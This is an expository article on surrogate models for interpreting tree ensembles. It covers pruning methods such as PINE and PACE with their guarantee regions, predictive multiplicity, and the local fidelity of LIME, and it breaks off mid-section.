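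They make up half of all defendants, although $\alpha=0.8$ required only 20%. The excess comes from ties, which are common when a score depends only on bins. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$ plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. In Yajima and Matsui's experiments, the share of test inputs inside the region closely followed $1-\alpha$ across the 12 data sets.

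The probability $1-\alpha$ is also an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. For one particular calibration set, coverage varies around that level with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}},$$

as follows from a theorem that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for independent data without ties. For Adult, with about 5,200 calibration inputs, the deviation at $\alpha=0.05$ is 0.3 percentage points. Seeds has only about 34. Its threshold at $\alpha=0.05$ is simply the highest calibration score, and the chance that the region covers less than 95% of future inputs is $0.95^{34}$, or about 17%. A developer who wants more certainty can calibrate at a slightly stricter level.

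*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses the same threshold to detect outliers. Anything above it counts as an outlier, and the detector is guaranteed to wrongly flag at most a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs. People would normally choose a small $\alpha$ for this purpose. PINE's main experiments go up to 0.8, where the detector could reject 80% of ordinary inputs. The region then holds roughly the most typical fifth of the data, so it no longer separates plausible inputs from implausible ones.

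### How many combinations remain to be searched

The score has a useful mathematical property. Let $A_\tau$ be the set of bin combinations whose score is at most $\tau$. Each of them has probability at least $e^{-\tau}$, and all probabilities together sum to 1, so

$$1\ \ge\ \sum_{\tilde x\in A_\tau}p(\tilde x)\ \ge\ |A_\tau|\,e^{-\tau},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |A_\tau|\le e^{\tau}.$$

With eight features and four bins each, there are $4^8=65{,}536$ combinations. A threshold of 9 would leave at most 8,103 of them. A threshold above 11.1 would give a limit higher than 65,536, so the bound would not rule out any combinations.

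The bound counts combinations of bins, which can be much coarser than the ensemble's cells. If the ensemble uses ten thresholds on each of the eight features, it has $11^8$ cells, or about 3,270 for each bin combination on average. The original and pruned ensembles may agree in some of those cells and differ in others. Yajima and Matsui's pseudocode gives $e^{\tau(\alpha)}$ as a limit, up to a constant factor, on the number of rounds in the loop. That follows if each combination is a single cell, as when every feature is binary. With numeric features, one combination could produce many counterexamples one after another, because each counterexample settles only its own cell.

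The bound also doesn't limit how long each search takes. The oracle doesn't check the combinations one at a time, and the solver may need a long time to prove that even a small region contains no counterexample.

### Results on 12 data sets

Yajima and Matsui trained XGBoost ensembles of 30 trees, each two comparisons deep, on 12 public data sets with five random splits. They minimised the exact number of trees. Pruning over the whole input space removed 35.2% of the trees on average. PINE removed 44.6% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 67.8% at $\alpha=0.8$, while mean fidelity on the test data fell from 99.96% to 99.15%. Seven of the data sets show how much the results varied:

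| Data set | Trees kept, whole space | Trees kept, $\alpha=0.05$ | Trees kept, $\alpha=0.8$ | Fidelity, $\alpha=0.8$ | Seconds, whole space | Seconds, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 23.6 | 23.6 | 15.8 | 100.0% | 74.7 | 9.3 |
| Balance-Scale | 8.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 96.0% | 43.2 | 11.7 |
| Breast cancer | 22.2 | 20.2 | 3.6 | 98.2% | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 12.6 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 100.0% | 12.2 | 0.3 |
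| JM1 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 99.9% | 165.5 | 3.4 |
| Pima diabetes | 24.8 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 98.3% | 42.5 | 12.0 |
| Spambase | 29.2 | 28.2 | 15.4 | 99.4% | 875.5 | 6.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 9.7 | 99.15% | 121.7 | 4.3 |

A surrogate with ten trees is considerably easier to read than one with 20. The largest reduction is on the breast cancer dataset, from 22 trees to fewer than four.

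Yajima and Matsui attribute the gains to impossible inputs, which can force whole-space pruning to keep extra trees. Besides the impossible COMPAS defendant, they give a case from Adult that combines preschool as the highest level of education with 13.5 years of schooling, and "never married" with the family role "wife". (The half year probably appears because the oracle reports the centre of a cell.)

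The COMPAS results fit this explanation well. Leaving at most about 5% of future inputs out of the guarantee nearly halved the ensemble, from 12.6 trees to 6.8, and fidelity stayed at 100.0%, so a small region outside the data must have been responsible for most of the extra trees.

It doesn't fit Adult nearly as well. There, restricting the guarantee to plausible inputs saved no trees at $\alpha=0.05$ and almost none at $\alpha=0.1$. The number of trees kept fell substantially only at higher levels, to 18.8 at $\alpha=0.4$ and 16.2 at $\alpha=0.6$, where the guarantee leaves out a large share of real people. Perhaps some impossible inputs still score as plausible at low levels, or the real inputs alone require most of the trees. The two counterexamples show that PINE can ignore impossible people, but they don't show how many trees this saves.

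The averages are grounds for the same doubt. Going from the whole space to $\alpha=0.05$, which mainly drops the guarantee on rare and impossible inputs, removed another 9.4% of the original trees. Going from 0.05 to 0.8 removed a further 23.2%, so more than two thirds of PINE's total gain came from giving up the guarantee on inputs that do occur.

Balance-Scale is a useful check because its 625 rows cover every combination of four features with five values each, so the data have no gaps that PINE could leave out. As expected, the restriction saved only one tree, even at $\alpha=0.8$. Fidelity fell to 96.0%, the lowest in the table.

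### Why a slightly smaller region can take longer

On Pima diabetes, pruning over the whole space removed 17.3% of the trees in 42.5 seconds. PINE at $\alpha=0.05$ removed 22.7% but took 48.1 seconds, even though it had a smaller region to check. At $\alpha=0.8$ it removed 55.3% in 12.0 seconds.

The reason is that the solver must track the score as well as the trees. It needs a yes/no variable for each bin of each feature, and another for each pair of bins on every link of the Chow-Liu tree. For eight features with four bins each, that is up to $8\times4+7\times16=144$ variables, while the paths through 30 trees of depth two need only 60 in FIPE's encoding. The additional variables are the same for every $\alpha$, but at $\alpha=0.05$ adding them excludes only a little of what the solver would otherwise search.

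The round counts support this account. PINE needed fewer rounds than whole-space pruning, 19.2 compared with 24.6, because there were fewer counterexamples to find. But each round took about 2.5 seconds instead of 1.7. At $\alpha=0.6$, PINE averaged 11 rounds of about 1.8 seconds each, so the saving in rounds easily outweighed the extra work per round.

The slowdown was worst on Adult, where pruning over the whole space took 74.7 seconds, while PINE at $\alpha=0.1$ took 242.0 seconds and removed hardly any more trees. At $\alpha=0.05$, PINE was also slower on Balance-Scale and Seeds, but it was faster on the other eight data sets, including Spambase, where the time fell from 875.5 seconds to 272.9. At $\alpha=0.8$, it was faster on all 12.

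Deeper trees remain a problem even with a small region. For 30 trees at $\alpha=0.8$, the results averaged over the 12 data sets were:

| Depth | Trees removed | Seconds | Rounds | Data sets with at most 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9% | 3.82 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.1% | 21.77 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 180.36 | 11.3 | 3 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 932.75 | 13.2 | 6 |

Three more levels of depth multiplied the running time by 244, and PINE then removed almost nothing on half of the data sets. At depth three, going from 10 trees to 50 also raised the average time from 1.89 seconds to 755.46, although PINE still removed 47.0% of the trees. FIPE's exact version removed 37% from XGBoost ensembles of that size and depth. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different data sets, but it suggests that deep ensembles are not easy to prune even when the guarantee is limited to a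 fifth of the data.

### Proved for a fifth of inputs, measured at 99%

At $\alpha=0.8$ the proof covers as little as 20% of future inputs, but measured fidelity averaged 99.15%. The two models cannot disagree inside the region, so all the disagreements were outside it. If the region held exactly 20% of the test inputs, the models agreed on about 98.9% of those outside it.

That is surprisingly high for inputs outside the guarantee region. A likely explanation is that PINE's loop starts with the whole fit set, 64% of the data, and the pruner has to reproduce the original decision on all of it before the oracle begins its search. Agreement is therefore also certain in every cell that contains a fit example, even outside the region.

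In the impossible-defendant example, the region at $\alpha=0.8$ contains only defendants with no prior offences, so the misleading learner that always votes "low risk" is faithful there. PINE would not return it, because the pruner must also reproduce the "high risk" decisions for the 200 defendants in the fit set with more than three prior offences. The only single learner that reproduces those decisions without an error on the other defendants is the one that agrees with the ensemble on every real defendant.

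The data sets show the same pattern. COMPAS has 12 yes/no features and about 4,400 fit examples, so most test inputs probably share a cell with a fit example, and fidelity was 100.0% at every level of $\alpha$. On Balance-Scale, no two rows are alike. If the ensemble uses every threshold, each row has its own cell, and agreement on the fit set does not guarantee agreement on any test input. This would explain why the surrogate was least reliable there. On average, PINE at $\alpha=0.8$ needed only 2.2 rounds at depth two, so the weights that reproduced the fit set required very little correction.

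Yajima and Matsui also ran ForestPrune, a method that cuts branches off trees and allows a small loss of accuracy, and measured its fidelity inside PINE's region at $\alpha=0.8$. On COMPAS, ForestPrune removed 98.3% of the leaves, leaving about two of 120, enough for a single split. The pruned model agreed with the original on 90.09% of all test inputs and on 100.00% of those in the region. On Pima diabetes, about four leaves were enough for 100.00% agreement inside the region and 92.21% overall. These figures come from test data and don't prove agreement on the rest of the region, but they suggest that the original model's predictions on the most typical fifth of the data can be very easy to reproduce.

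ForestPrune did make mistakes inside the region on other data sets. On Adult, it agreed with the original model on 94.02% of test inputs inside the region and 96.02% of all test inputs, so typical inputs are not always easier to match. PINE also did better than pruning methods that kept the same number of trees. Its fidelity averaged 99.57% across the levels of $\alpha$, while the best of 18 alternatives reached 96.74%. The comparison doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from the oracle and how much from reproducing the fit set with new weights.

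The proof is most useful for questions about inputs that nobody has listed. A bank can check the surrogate on one applicant by running both models, but it can't check a claim such as "no applicant with this income is refused" that way, or a search for the smallest change that would reverse a refusal. If a developer adds the condition $s(x)\le\tau(\alpha)$ to such a search on the surrogate, the answer also holds for the opaque model. The search can consider about 95% of the people who might apply at $\alpha=0.05$, but only about 20% at $\alpha=0.8$, which may leave out many applicants who were refused.

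### Choosing α on held-out data

Yajima and Matsui propose two rules for choosing $\alpha$. Both need a separate sample that is not used for fitting, calibration or the final test. The developer first sets a fidelity target and builds a surrogate for each of eight levels of $\alpha$, from 0.05 to 0.95. Under the *empirical* rule, the developer chooses the largest $\alpha$ whose surrogate reaches the target on the sample. Under the *confidence-bound* rule, the developer chooses the largest $\alpha$ for which the upper confidence limit on the mismatch rate, corrected for the eight attempts, is low enough, and keeps the original ensemble if no level passes.

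| Target fidelity | Rule | Trees removed | Mean test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Empirical | 70.8% | 98.77% |
| 95% | Confidence bound | 57.2% | 99.72% |
| 99% | Empirical | 61.1% | 98.76% |
| 99% | Confidence bound | 39.2% | 99.96% |

The empirical rule missed the 99% target on average, probably because it tends to select surrogates whose agreement on the selection sample was high by chance. The confidence-bound rule met both targets. Its average reduction at the 99% target understates what many users would get, because the average includes four data sets on which the rule kept the full ensemble, each counted as 0% removed. On the other eight, it removed about 59% of the ensemble.

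For a claim about average agreement, the confidence-bound rule is much stronger than conformal calibration. At the 95% target, the rule chose $\alpha=0.95$ on eight data sets. With that $\alpha$, calibration guarantees agreement with a probability of only 5%, while the held-out sample supports a rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. A developer who cares only about the average rate could do without the proof.

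But neither rule accounts for where the surrogate is guaranteed to agree with the original model. At the 95% target, the empirical rule chose $\alpha=0.95$, the highest level available, for all 12 data sets. Measured fidelity hardly depends on the region, so a rule based on fidelity alone tends to choose the smallest region available. Someone who wants to search the surrogate for explanations has to decide first what share of future cases the proof must cover, then choose $\alpha$ to match and accept the number of trees this requires.

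## Must a surrogate copy decisions the model barely made?

PINE leaves unusual inputs out of its guarantee. Akkerman and colleagues also leave out inputs that the opaque model almost decided the other way. If 51 of 100 trees vote to refuse a loan and 49 vote to grant it, a forest trained on slightly different data might well grant it. The surrogate may also need several extra trees to copy the refusal. But the bank did refuse the applicant, and people may have the most reason to contest narrow refusals.

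The method is called PACE (Prune-And-Compress Ensemble). Unlike PINE, it grows new trees before it prunes, so the surrogate can contain trees that are not in the opaque model.

### A region with two thresholds

An input has to pass two tests to be in PACE's guarantee region. One concerns the opaque model's confidence margin. If the model assigns $x$ to class $c$, its weighted lead over every other class $c'$ must exceed a threshold $\eta$:

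$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\big(h_m^{(c)}(x)-h_m^{(c')}(x)\big)>\eta .$$

The effect of a given $\eta$ depends on the scale of the ensemble's weights, because doubling all the weights doubles every margin. If the weights add up to 1 and each tree votes for one of two classes, $\eta=0.1$ leaves out every input on which the winning class has 55% of the vote or less. In the three-tree loan example, incomes above 30,000 and up to 50,000 split the trees two to one, a margin of one third, and all other incomes have a margin of 1. Setting $\eta=0.5$ would therefore limit the guarantee to those other incomes.

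The other test uses an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers that dates from 2008. Its trees split the training data at randomly chosen thresholds on randomly chosen features. An unusual example tends to end up alone after a few splits, while an example in a crowd takes many. Each isolation tree gives an input the corrected path length

$$b(x)=d(x)+c(s),$$

where $d(x)$ is the depth of the leaf that the input reaches and $s$ is the number of training examples in that leaf. The correction $c(s)$ estimates how many more splits it would take to isolate the input from them. It is 0 for one example, 1 for two, and

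$$c(s)=2\big(\ln(s-1)+0.577\big)-\frac{2(s-1)}{s}$$

for more. An input that reaches a leaf at depth 3 with one training example scores 3, while one that reaches a leaf at depth 8 with ten examples scores 11.7. PACE adds up the scores from all the isolation trees and requires the total to be at least $\delta$. A higher score means a more typical input, the reverse of PINE's scale.

In their experiments, Akkerman and colleagues rescale $\delta$ to the proportion of samples that the isolation forest flags as outliers, so $\delta=0$ keeps everything and $\delta=0.4$ leaves out roughly the least typical 40%. Yajima and Matsui calibrate PINE's threshold on separate data, which gives a guarantee about future inputs. PACE has no such step, so at $\delta=0.4$ it doesn't guarantee that 60% of future applicants will fall inside the region.

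Isolation forests can also miss impossible inputs. Every split leaves training examples on both sides, so an impossible input always ends up in a leaf with real ones. Take the two features "no prior offences" and "more than three prior offences", and suppose each isolation tree uses 256 defendants: 128 with none, 77 with one to three and 51 with more than three. Half of the trees split on "no prior offences" first, and there the impossible defendant, who has both features, lands among the 128. In the other half it lands among the 51. Its average path length is 8.9, compared with 8.5 for the real defendants with more than three prior offences. No value of $\delta$ can exclude the impossible defendant and keep those real ones, although PINE's score separated them easily. (With all 12 COMPAS features the result could be different.)

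### Growing trees before pruning

PACE enlarges the pool of available trees with a technique from optimisation called column generation:

1. List the training examples that lie inside the guarantee region and solve FIPE's linear program on them, which minimises total weight while keeping every lead at 1 or more.
2. Add counterexamples from the region and solve again, as in FIPE, until none remain.
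3. Read off the dual values of the linear program. There is one value $v_{x,c'}\ge 0$ for each listed input $x$ and rival class $c'$. It measures how fast the total weight would fall if the program required a slightly smaller lead there. Where the lead is already above 1, the dual value is zero.
4. Search for a new tree $h$ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{c'\ne c}v_{x,c'}\big(h^{(c)}(x)-h^{(c')}(x)\big).$$

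5. If the sum is greater than 1, add the tree to the pool and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The threshold is 1 because each unit of weight on the new tree adds 1 to the total, while the sum measures how much weight that unit saves on the other trees. Step 4 is an ordinary training problem in which the examples are the listed inputs, the labels are the opaque model's decisions, and the dual values set how much each example counts. The new tree therefore concentrates on the inputs that take the most weight to get right with the current pool.

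In the earlier example of five equal trees, each outvoted by the other four in one cell, the linear program gives every tree a weight of $\tfrac13$, for a total of $\tfrac53$, and each of the five cells has a dual value of $\tfrac13$. An existing tree votes with the ensemble in four of these cells and against it in one, so its sum is $\tfrac43-\tfrac13=1$ and another copy of it would not lower the total. A new tree that votes with the ensemble in all five has a sum of $\tfrac53$, so PACE adds it. If the new tree also matches the ensemble in all the other cells, it can replace all five trees with a weight of 1, where pruning alone had to keep three, and no further tree can lower the total.

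When the search stops, PACE's second phase combines the original and new trees and solves the exact program to find the fewest trees, again checking each answer for counterexamples.

The stopping test depends on how thorough the search in step 4 is. If an exact search finds no tree with a sum above 1, then no tree of the permitted kind can reduce the total weight further, which Akkerman and colleagues call the pruning guarantee. Their experiments grow the new trees with scikit-learn, whose tree learner picks one split at a time and can miss the best tree. PACE may then stop too early and return a larger surrogate than necessary. The surrogate is still faithful, because the oracle checks the finished surrogate regardless of how its trees were found. Even an exact search would not prove that the surrogate has the fewest possible trees, because the test only checks whether the total weight can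 be reduced.

### An oracle that accepts any counterexample

The oracle in *Free Lunch in the Forest* searches for the input on which the pruned ensemble favours a wrong class most strongly. PACE's oracle only checks whether the region contains an input on which a wrong class is ahead, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds.

This suits constraint programming, which handles logical conditions on whole-number variables directly. PACE gives each leaf a yes/no variable, requires exactly one "yes" per tree, and makes a "yes" imply every comparison on the path to that leaf. FIPE has to translate these implications into linear inequalities. The confidence test needs no new variables, because it only raises the original ensemble's required lead from 0 to $\eta$. The plausibility test takes more computation, because the solver must also track the input's path through every isolation tree.

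Because the solver accepts only whole numbers, PACE multiplies the weights by a billion and rounds them. This avoids the numerical tolerances that weaken FIPE's certificate, but the proof applies to the rounded ensembles, which could differ from the real ones where a vote is almost exactly tied. As with FIPE, the oracle doesn't report inputs on which the surrogate ties. The solver also tracks only which thresholds of the original ensemble and the isolation forest each feature value falls between. New trees must therefore split only at those thresholds, or the solver could miss differences between inputs that the new trees separate. This should be easy to arrange in the experiments, because continuous features have only ten levels.

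Akkerman and colleagues tested the oracle separately by using the linear program to prune over the whole input space, without adding new trees. For random forests, the new oracle helped least with 50 trees of depth seven, where pruning was still up to 37 times faster than with FIPE's oracle. They report much larger gains in general.

The comparison covers only the data sets on which both methods finished within 20 hours: nine of 11 for ensembles of 50 trees, eight for 100 trees and five for 200. Pruning with the new oracle finished on 11, 11 and ten, so the comparison leaves out the data sets where FIPE did worst. In a further test on 100 trees of depth three, accepting any counterexample meant that the solver had to find more of them, because each one ruled out less, but it found each one so quickly that the total time still fell.

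### From 58 trees to three

The most striking result comes from the FICO credit data, with a random forest of 100 trees of depth two. Matching the forest on every possible input took 58 trees, while PACE with $\eta=0.1$ and no plausibility test needed three.

On FICO, new trees made almost no difference when the guarantee covered the whole input space, but they became useful when it covered a smaller region. At $\delta=0.4$, with no confidence test, pruning alone kept 18 trees and PACE kept four. On COMPAS, new trees roughly halved the surrogate's size even without restricting the region.

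A simple argument shows why a margin can limit the size of a surrogate. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and each tree votes for one of two classes. Draw $k$ trees at random, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight and allowing repeats, and let them vote equally. On an input with a margin above $\eta$, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that they fail to reproduce the decision below $e^{-k\eta^2/2}$. If the region contains $N$ cells, at least one such draw gets all of them right when

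$$N e^{-k\eta^2/2}\le 1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad k\ \ge\ \frac{2\ln N}{\eta^2}.$$

This bound does not depend on the size of the original ensemble, but it quadruples when the margin is halved. FICO has 17 yes/no features and therefore at most 131,072 cells, so the bound is 95 trees for $\eta=0.5$ and 2,357 for $\eta=0.1$. This is far too loose to explain a surrogate of three trees, so redundancy in the forest and the search for good trees must account for much of that result.

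The fall from 58 trees to three also doesn't show how many extra trees are needed to copy close decisions about real people, because the confidence test drops close decisions everywhere, including on impossible combinations of features, where agreement doesn't matter. Akkerman and colleagues report the surrogates' sizes and running times, but not what share of applicants $\eta=0.1$ leaves out or how often the surrogate agrees with the forest on those applicants. That agreement can't be inferred from PINE's high fidelity outside its region, because PINE also has to match the whole fit set, whereas PACE removes the training examples outside its region before it starts.

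To separate the effects of pruning and new trees, Akkerman and colleagues ran each phase alone with $\eta=\delta=0.1$. These are three of their results for forests of 100 trees of depth two:

| Data set | Trees, pruning only | Seconds | Trees, new trees only | Seconds | Trees, full PACE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 8 | 48 | 269 | 3 | 1,238 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 14 | 25 | 56 | 3 | 617 |
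| Spambase | 7 | 52 | 60 | 811 | 5 | 2,314 |

Pruning inside the region removed at least 92 of the 100 trees in under a minute. Adding new trees reduced the surrogate by another one to five trees but took 44 to 155 times as long. For someone who has to read the result, going from eight trees to three easily justifies 20 minutes of computing, but going from four to three may not. Growing trees without the final pruning gave the largest surrogates, because the growing phase minimises total weight, which it can spread over many trees. On all three data sets, every tree in the final surrogate was new, so a reader would be studying rules that appear nowhere in the opaque model.

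PACE also did well when it had to agree with the original model on every input. On random forests of 50 single-comparison trees, it returned fewer trees than FIPE's exact version on six of 11 data sets and the same number on the other five. With AdaBoost, it returned fewer trees on eight data sets and only one tree on four of those, including Diabetes, where FIPE kept 23.

These single-tree results are puzzling. If one comparison reproduces all of an ensemble's decisions, and the ensemble predicts both classes, then its decision changes at only one threshold. At least one original tree must test that threshold and vote for the ensemble's class on each side, or the decision could not change there. FIPE could have kept that tree and deleted the rest. The results would make sense if the original trees gave fractional scores, or if the new trees were allowed more than one comparison.

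### Are close decisions arbitrary?

People who verify neural networks have adopted a similar restriction, mainly for practical reasons. Teuber and colleagues wanted to prove that a pruned network classifies inputs like the original, but pruning a network always changes its behaviour somewhere, so agreement over large parts of the input space is typically impossible. They therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence in its class is at least some level $q$. For the solver, they replace this condition with a minimum lead in the network's raw scores $z$ over every other class:

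$$z_i-z_j\ \ge\ \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $q=0.9$ the lead is about 2.2. The two conditions are equivalent with two classes, but with ten, the second also admits inputs on which the network's confidence is as low as 50%, so the tool has to prove agreement on a larger region than necessary. It still certified more than four times as many cases as a leading general-purpose verifier.

Teuber and colleagues justify relying on the original network's confidence on the grounds that they already trust the network. An auditor usually doesn't have that trust in the model. The region still includes decisions the opaque model gets wrong with high confidence, which is useful, but the model being audited also determines which of its decisions the surrogate need not copy.

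Akkerman and colleagues give a different justification. Models with similar accuracy can disagree about individuals, so copying a low-confidence decision may only preserve "an arbitrary choice among similarly valid alternatives". Breiman called such disagreement the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry conclude that accuracy alone cannot justify the choice of a model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls conflicting predictions by almost equally accurate models predictive multiplicity. One of its measures is ambiguity, the number of predictions that at least one competing model would change.

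There is good evidence that many decisions are arbitrary in this sense. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests on random resamples of the COMPAS data. For each defendant, they computed self-consistency, the probability that two of the forests agree. It was below 0.7 for about half the defendants, so at most about 82% of the forests gave the same answer for each of them. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction was effectively a coin flip.

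Such predictions are also often wrong. On an older version of the Adult data, Cooper and colleagues found an error rate close to 40% for people whose self-consistency was below 0.75, and 8% for everyone else. A surrogate that copies every close decision may therefore need many of its trees to reproduce mistakes, though an auditor may be looking for those mistakes.

The harder question is whether a small margin identifies the arbitrary decisions. It does if the ensemble consists of separately trained models with equal votes. Suppose a share $p$ of them votes for the winning class, so the margin is $m=2p-1$. In a large ensemble, the probability that two members agree is

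$$p^2+(1-p)^2=\frac{1+m^2}{2}.$$

A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a self-consistency of 0.505, so for this kind of ensemble, $\eta=0.1$ would leave out only decisions that are close to 50/50.

In an ordinary random forest, however, each vote comes from one tree, and the forest's decision is much more stable than a single tree's vote. Suppose 55% of the trees that training could produce from a given data set would vote to refuse an applicant. A forest of 100 independently drawn trees would refuse the applicant about 82% of the time and a forest of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time, although the average margin is 0.1 in both cases. Retraining the larger forest on the same data would therefore almost never change the decision, but training it on a new sample still might, as the COMPAS forests show.

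A wide margin can also be misleading. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) created data in which half of the test points came from a region where the two classes overlap completely, so no model could do better than chance there. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, the trees behaved similarly even in this region. The trees disagreed when each was trained on a fresh sample, and 200 trees trained on random resamples came fairly close to showing the full extent of this disagreement. Models that share their training data can thus agree on an answer that depends on which points happened to be sampled. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates and disagreement between models may coincide in simple settings but need not do so in general.

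Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, also found the margin insufficient by itself. They combine it with a measure of how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. In tests on language models, including some that classified tabular data, this combination tracked established measures of multiplicity better than existing consistency measures did. So a confidence threshold removes many arbitrary decisions from the region, but it also removes some stable ones and leaves some arbitrary ones.

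### The person near the boundary

Even if every close decision were arbitrary, a surrogate's errors on them would still matter, because arbitrariness is a reason to question a decision, and anyone questioning it needs to know what it was. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is refused by one model but would have been approved by an equally accurate one, and who may therefore have grounds to challenge the fairness of the refusal. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) warns that the harm can become systematic where a few companies or the government dominate a sector, because one arbitrary choice of model can then shut the same people out of important opportunities. According to *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), stakeholders routinely see this kind of arbitrariness as unfair.

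Researchers who study how to handle unstable predictions want people to examine those predictions more closely. Banerjee and colleagues use their consistency measure to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose showing the company using a model what share of equally accurate models would decide differently about each person. They argue that this would help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems refer to accuracy for specific persons. A reviewer who receives only the close cases would get little help from a surrogate whose guarantee excludes them.

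Close cases may also be more common in some groups than in others. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) relate disagreement between models to outliers, class separability and the structure of majority and minority groups in the data. Cooper and colleagues found more arbitrary predictions for men than for women on the older Adult data, but almost no difference by race on COMPAS, and they describe such group differences as rare. A developer can check for them by counting how many people in each group fall below $\eta$.

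In the loan example, any one of the three trees is faithful on the guarantee region at $\eta=0.5$, so a solver might return the one that approves every income above 30,000. An applicant who earns 35,000 and was refused by the opaque model, two votes to one, would then read in the surrogate that people with this income get loans.

Advice on how to reverse a refusal also gets worse, because the smallest change that reverses a decision usually ends just across the boundary, where the margin tends to be small. The opaque model would approve this applicant at an income just over 40,000. A search restricted to the guarantee region can only establish that an income above 50,000 is enough. The higher figure is safer, since all three trees would approve, but the applicant would have to earn more than 15,000 extra when a little over 5,000 would be enough.

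A developer could reduce the damage by computing the opaque model's margin for each applicant and marking the close cases as outside the guarantee. Someone who has only the surrogate can't do this, because its margins may not match the opaque model's.

On FICO, accepting errors on close decisions gave a surrogate of three trees. At $\delta=0.4$, PACE returned four trees that reproduce even the closest decisions, except ties, for roughly the most typical 60% of samples. With one more tree, the developer can therefore exempt unusual applicants from the agreement requirement instead of borderline ones, though some applicants will be both.

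## What can a surrogate promise when its region surrounds a single case?

An applicant whom a bank has refused may care little about how the bank's model treats everyone else. To explain the refusal, a developer can fit a simple model, called a *local surrogate*, to the opaque model's outputs near that applicant. PINE and PACE prove agreement with the opaque model inside their regions, but most local surrogates come only with a measurement of how closely they fit it.

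### What the kernel width decides

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs only the opaque model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. To explain an input $x$, LIME generates random inputs $z$, obtains the opaque model's score $f(z)$ for each, and chooses the simple model $g$ from a permitted class $G$ that solves

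$$\underset{g\in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a list of the words present in a text. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, for example by ruling out surrogates that use more than ten features. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The surrogate is usually linear, so the reader gets a short list of weighted features. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop.

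The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. An input at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at $2\sigma$ has a weight of 0.02. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) gives the default for tabular data with $d$ features as $\sigma=0.75\sqrt d$. If each feature is measured in standard deviations, someone who differs from the applicant by one standard deviation on every feature is $\sqrt d$ away and has a weight of $e^{-1/0.75^2}\approx0.17$, however many features there are. People who differ from the applicant on every feature can therefore influence the explanation.

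A very narrow neighbourhood has the opposite problem. In the three-tree loan example, take the share of trees that approve as the score. An applicant who earns 35,000 has a score of one third, as does everyone who earns between 31,000 and 39,000. A line fitted to those incomes fits perfectly, but it is flat, which implies that income has no effect. A line fitted to incomes from 20,000 to 60,000, all weighted equally, rises by about three percentage points per 1,000 of income and crosses one half at 40,000, where the decision changes. With any tree ensemble, a line fitted within a single cell is flat because the score is constant there.

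### Worse near the case than far from it

Laugel and colleagues tested LIME on a random forest trained on part of a data set of 1,000 points that form two interlocking half-moons. LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three inputs in different places, although the forest's decision boundary ran in a different direction near each one. They then kept each surrogate fixed and measured its agreement with the forest inside spheres of increasing radius around the input. Agreement was significantly worse in the small spheres than in the large ones, so the surrogates, which were meant to be local, described the overall shape of the boundary better than the part nearest the input.

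They attribute this to how LIME samples. It draws inputs from the whole range of the data, regardless of where the case lies, and then gives nearby inputs more weight. Too few samples land near the closest part of the decision boundary, so features that matter across the whole data set can hide those that matter locally.

They propose finding that stretch first. The method searches in spheres of growing radius around the case until it finds an input with a different decision. It then samples uniformly around that input and fits the surrogate to those samples. For the applicant who earns 35,000, it would sample incomes near 40,000, where the score jumps from one third to two thirds.

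They compared this method with LIME at its default width and at a narrower width tuned for each data set. The table gives the average local fidelity around the test cases, where 1 is perfect:

| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
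| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width made little difference except on the half-moons, so most of the improvement came from changing where the samples were drawn. But the surrogate now describes the boundary rather than the applicant's surroundings. If the nearest boundary is far away, the explanation centres on someone very different from the applicant.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

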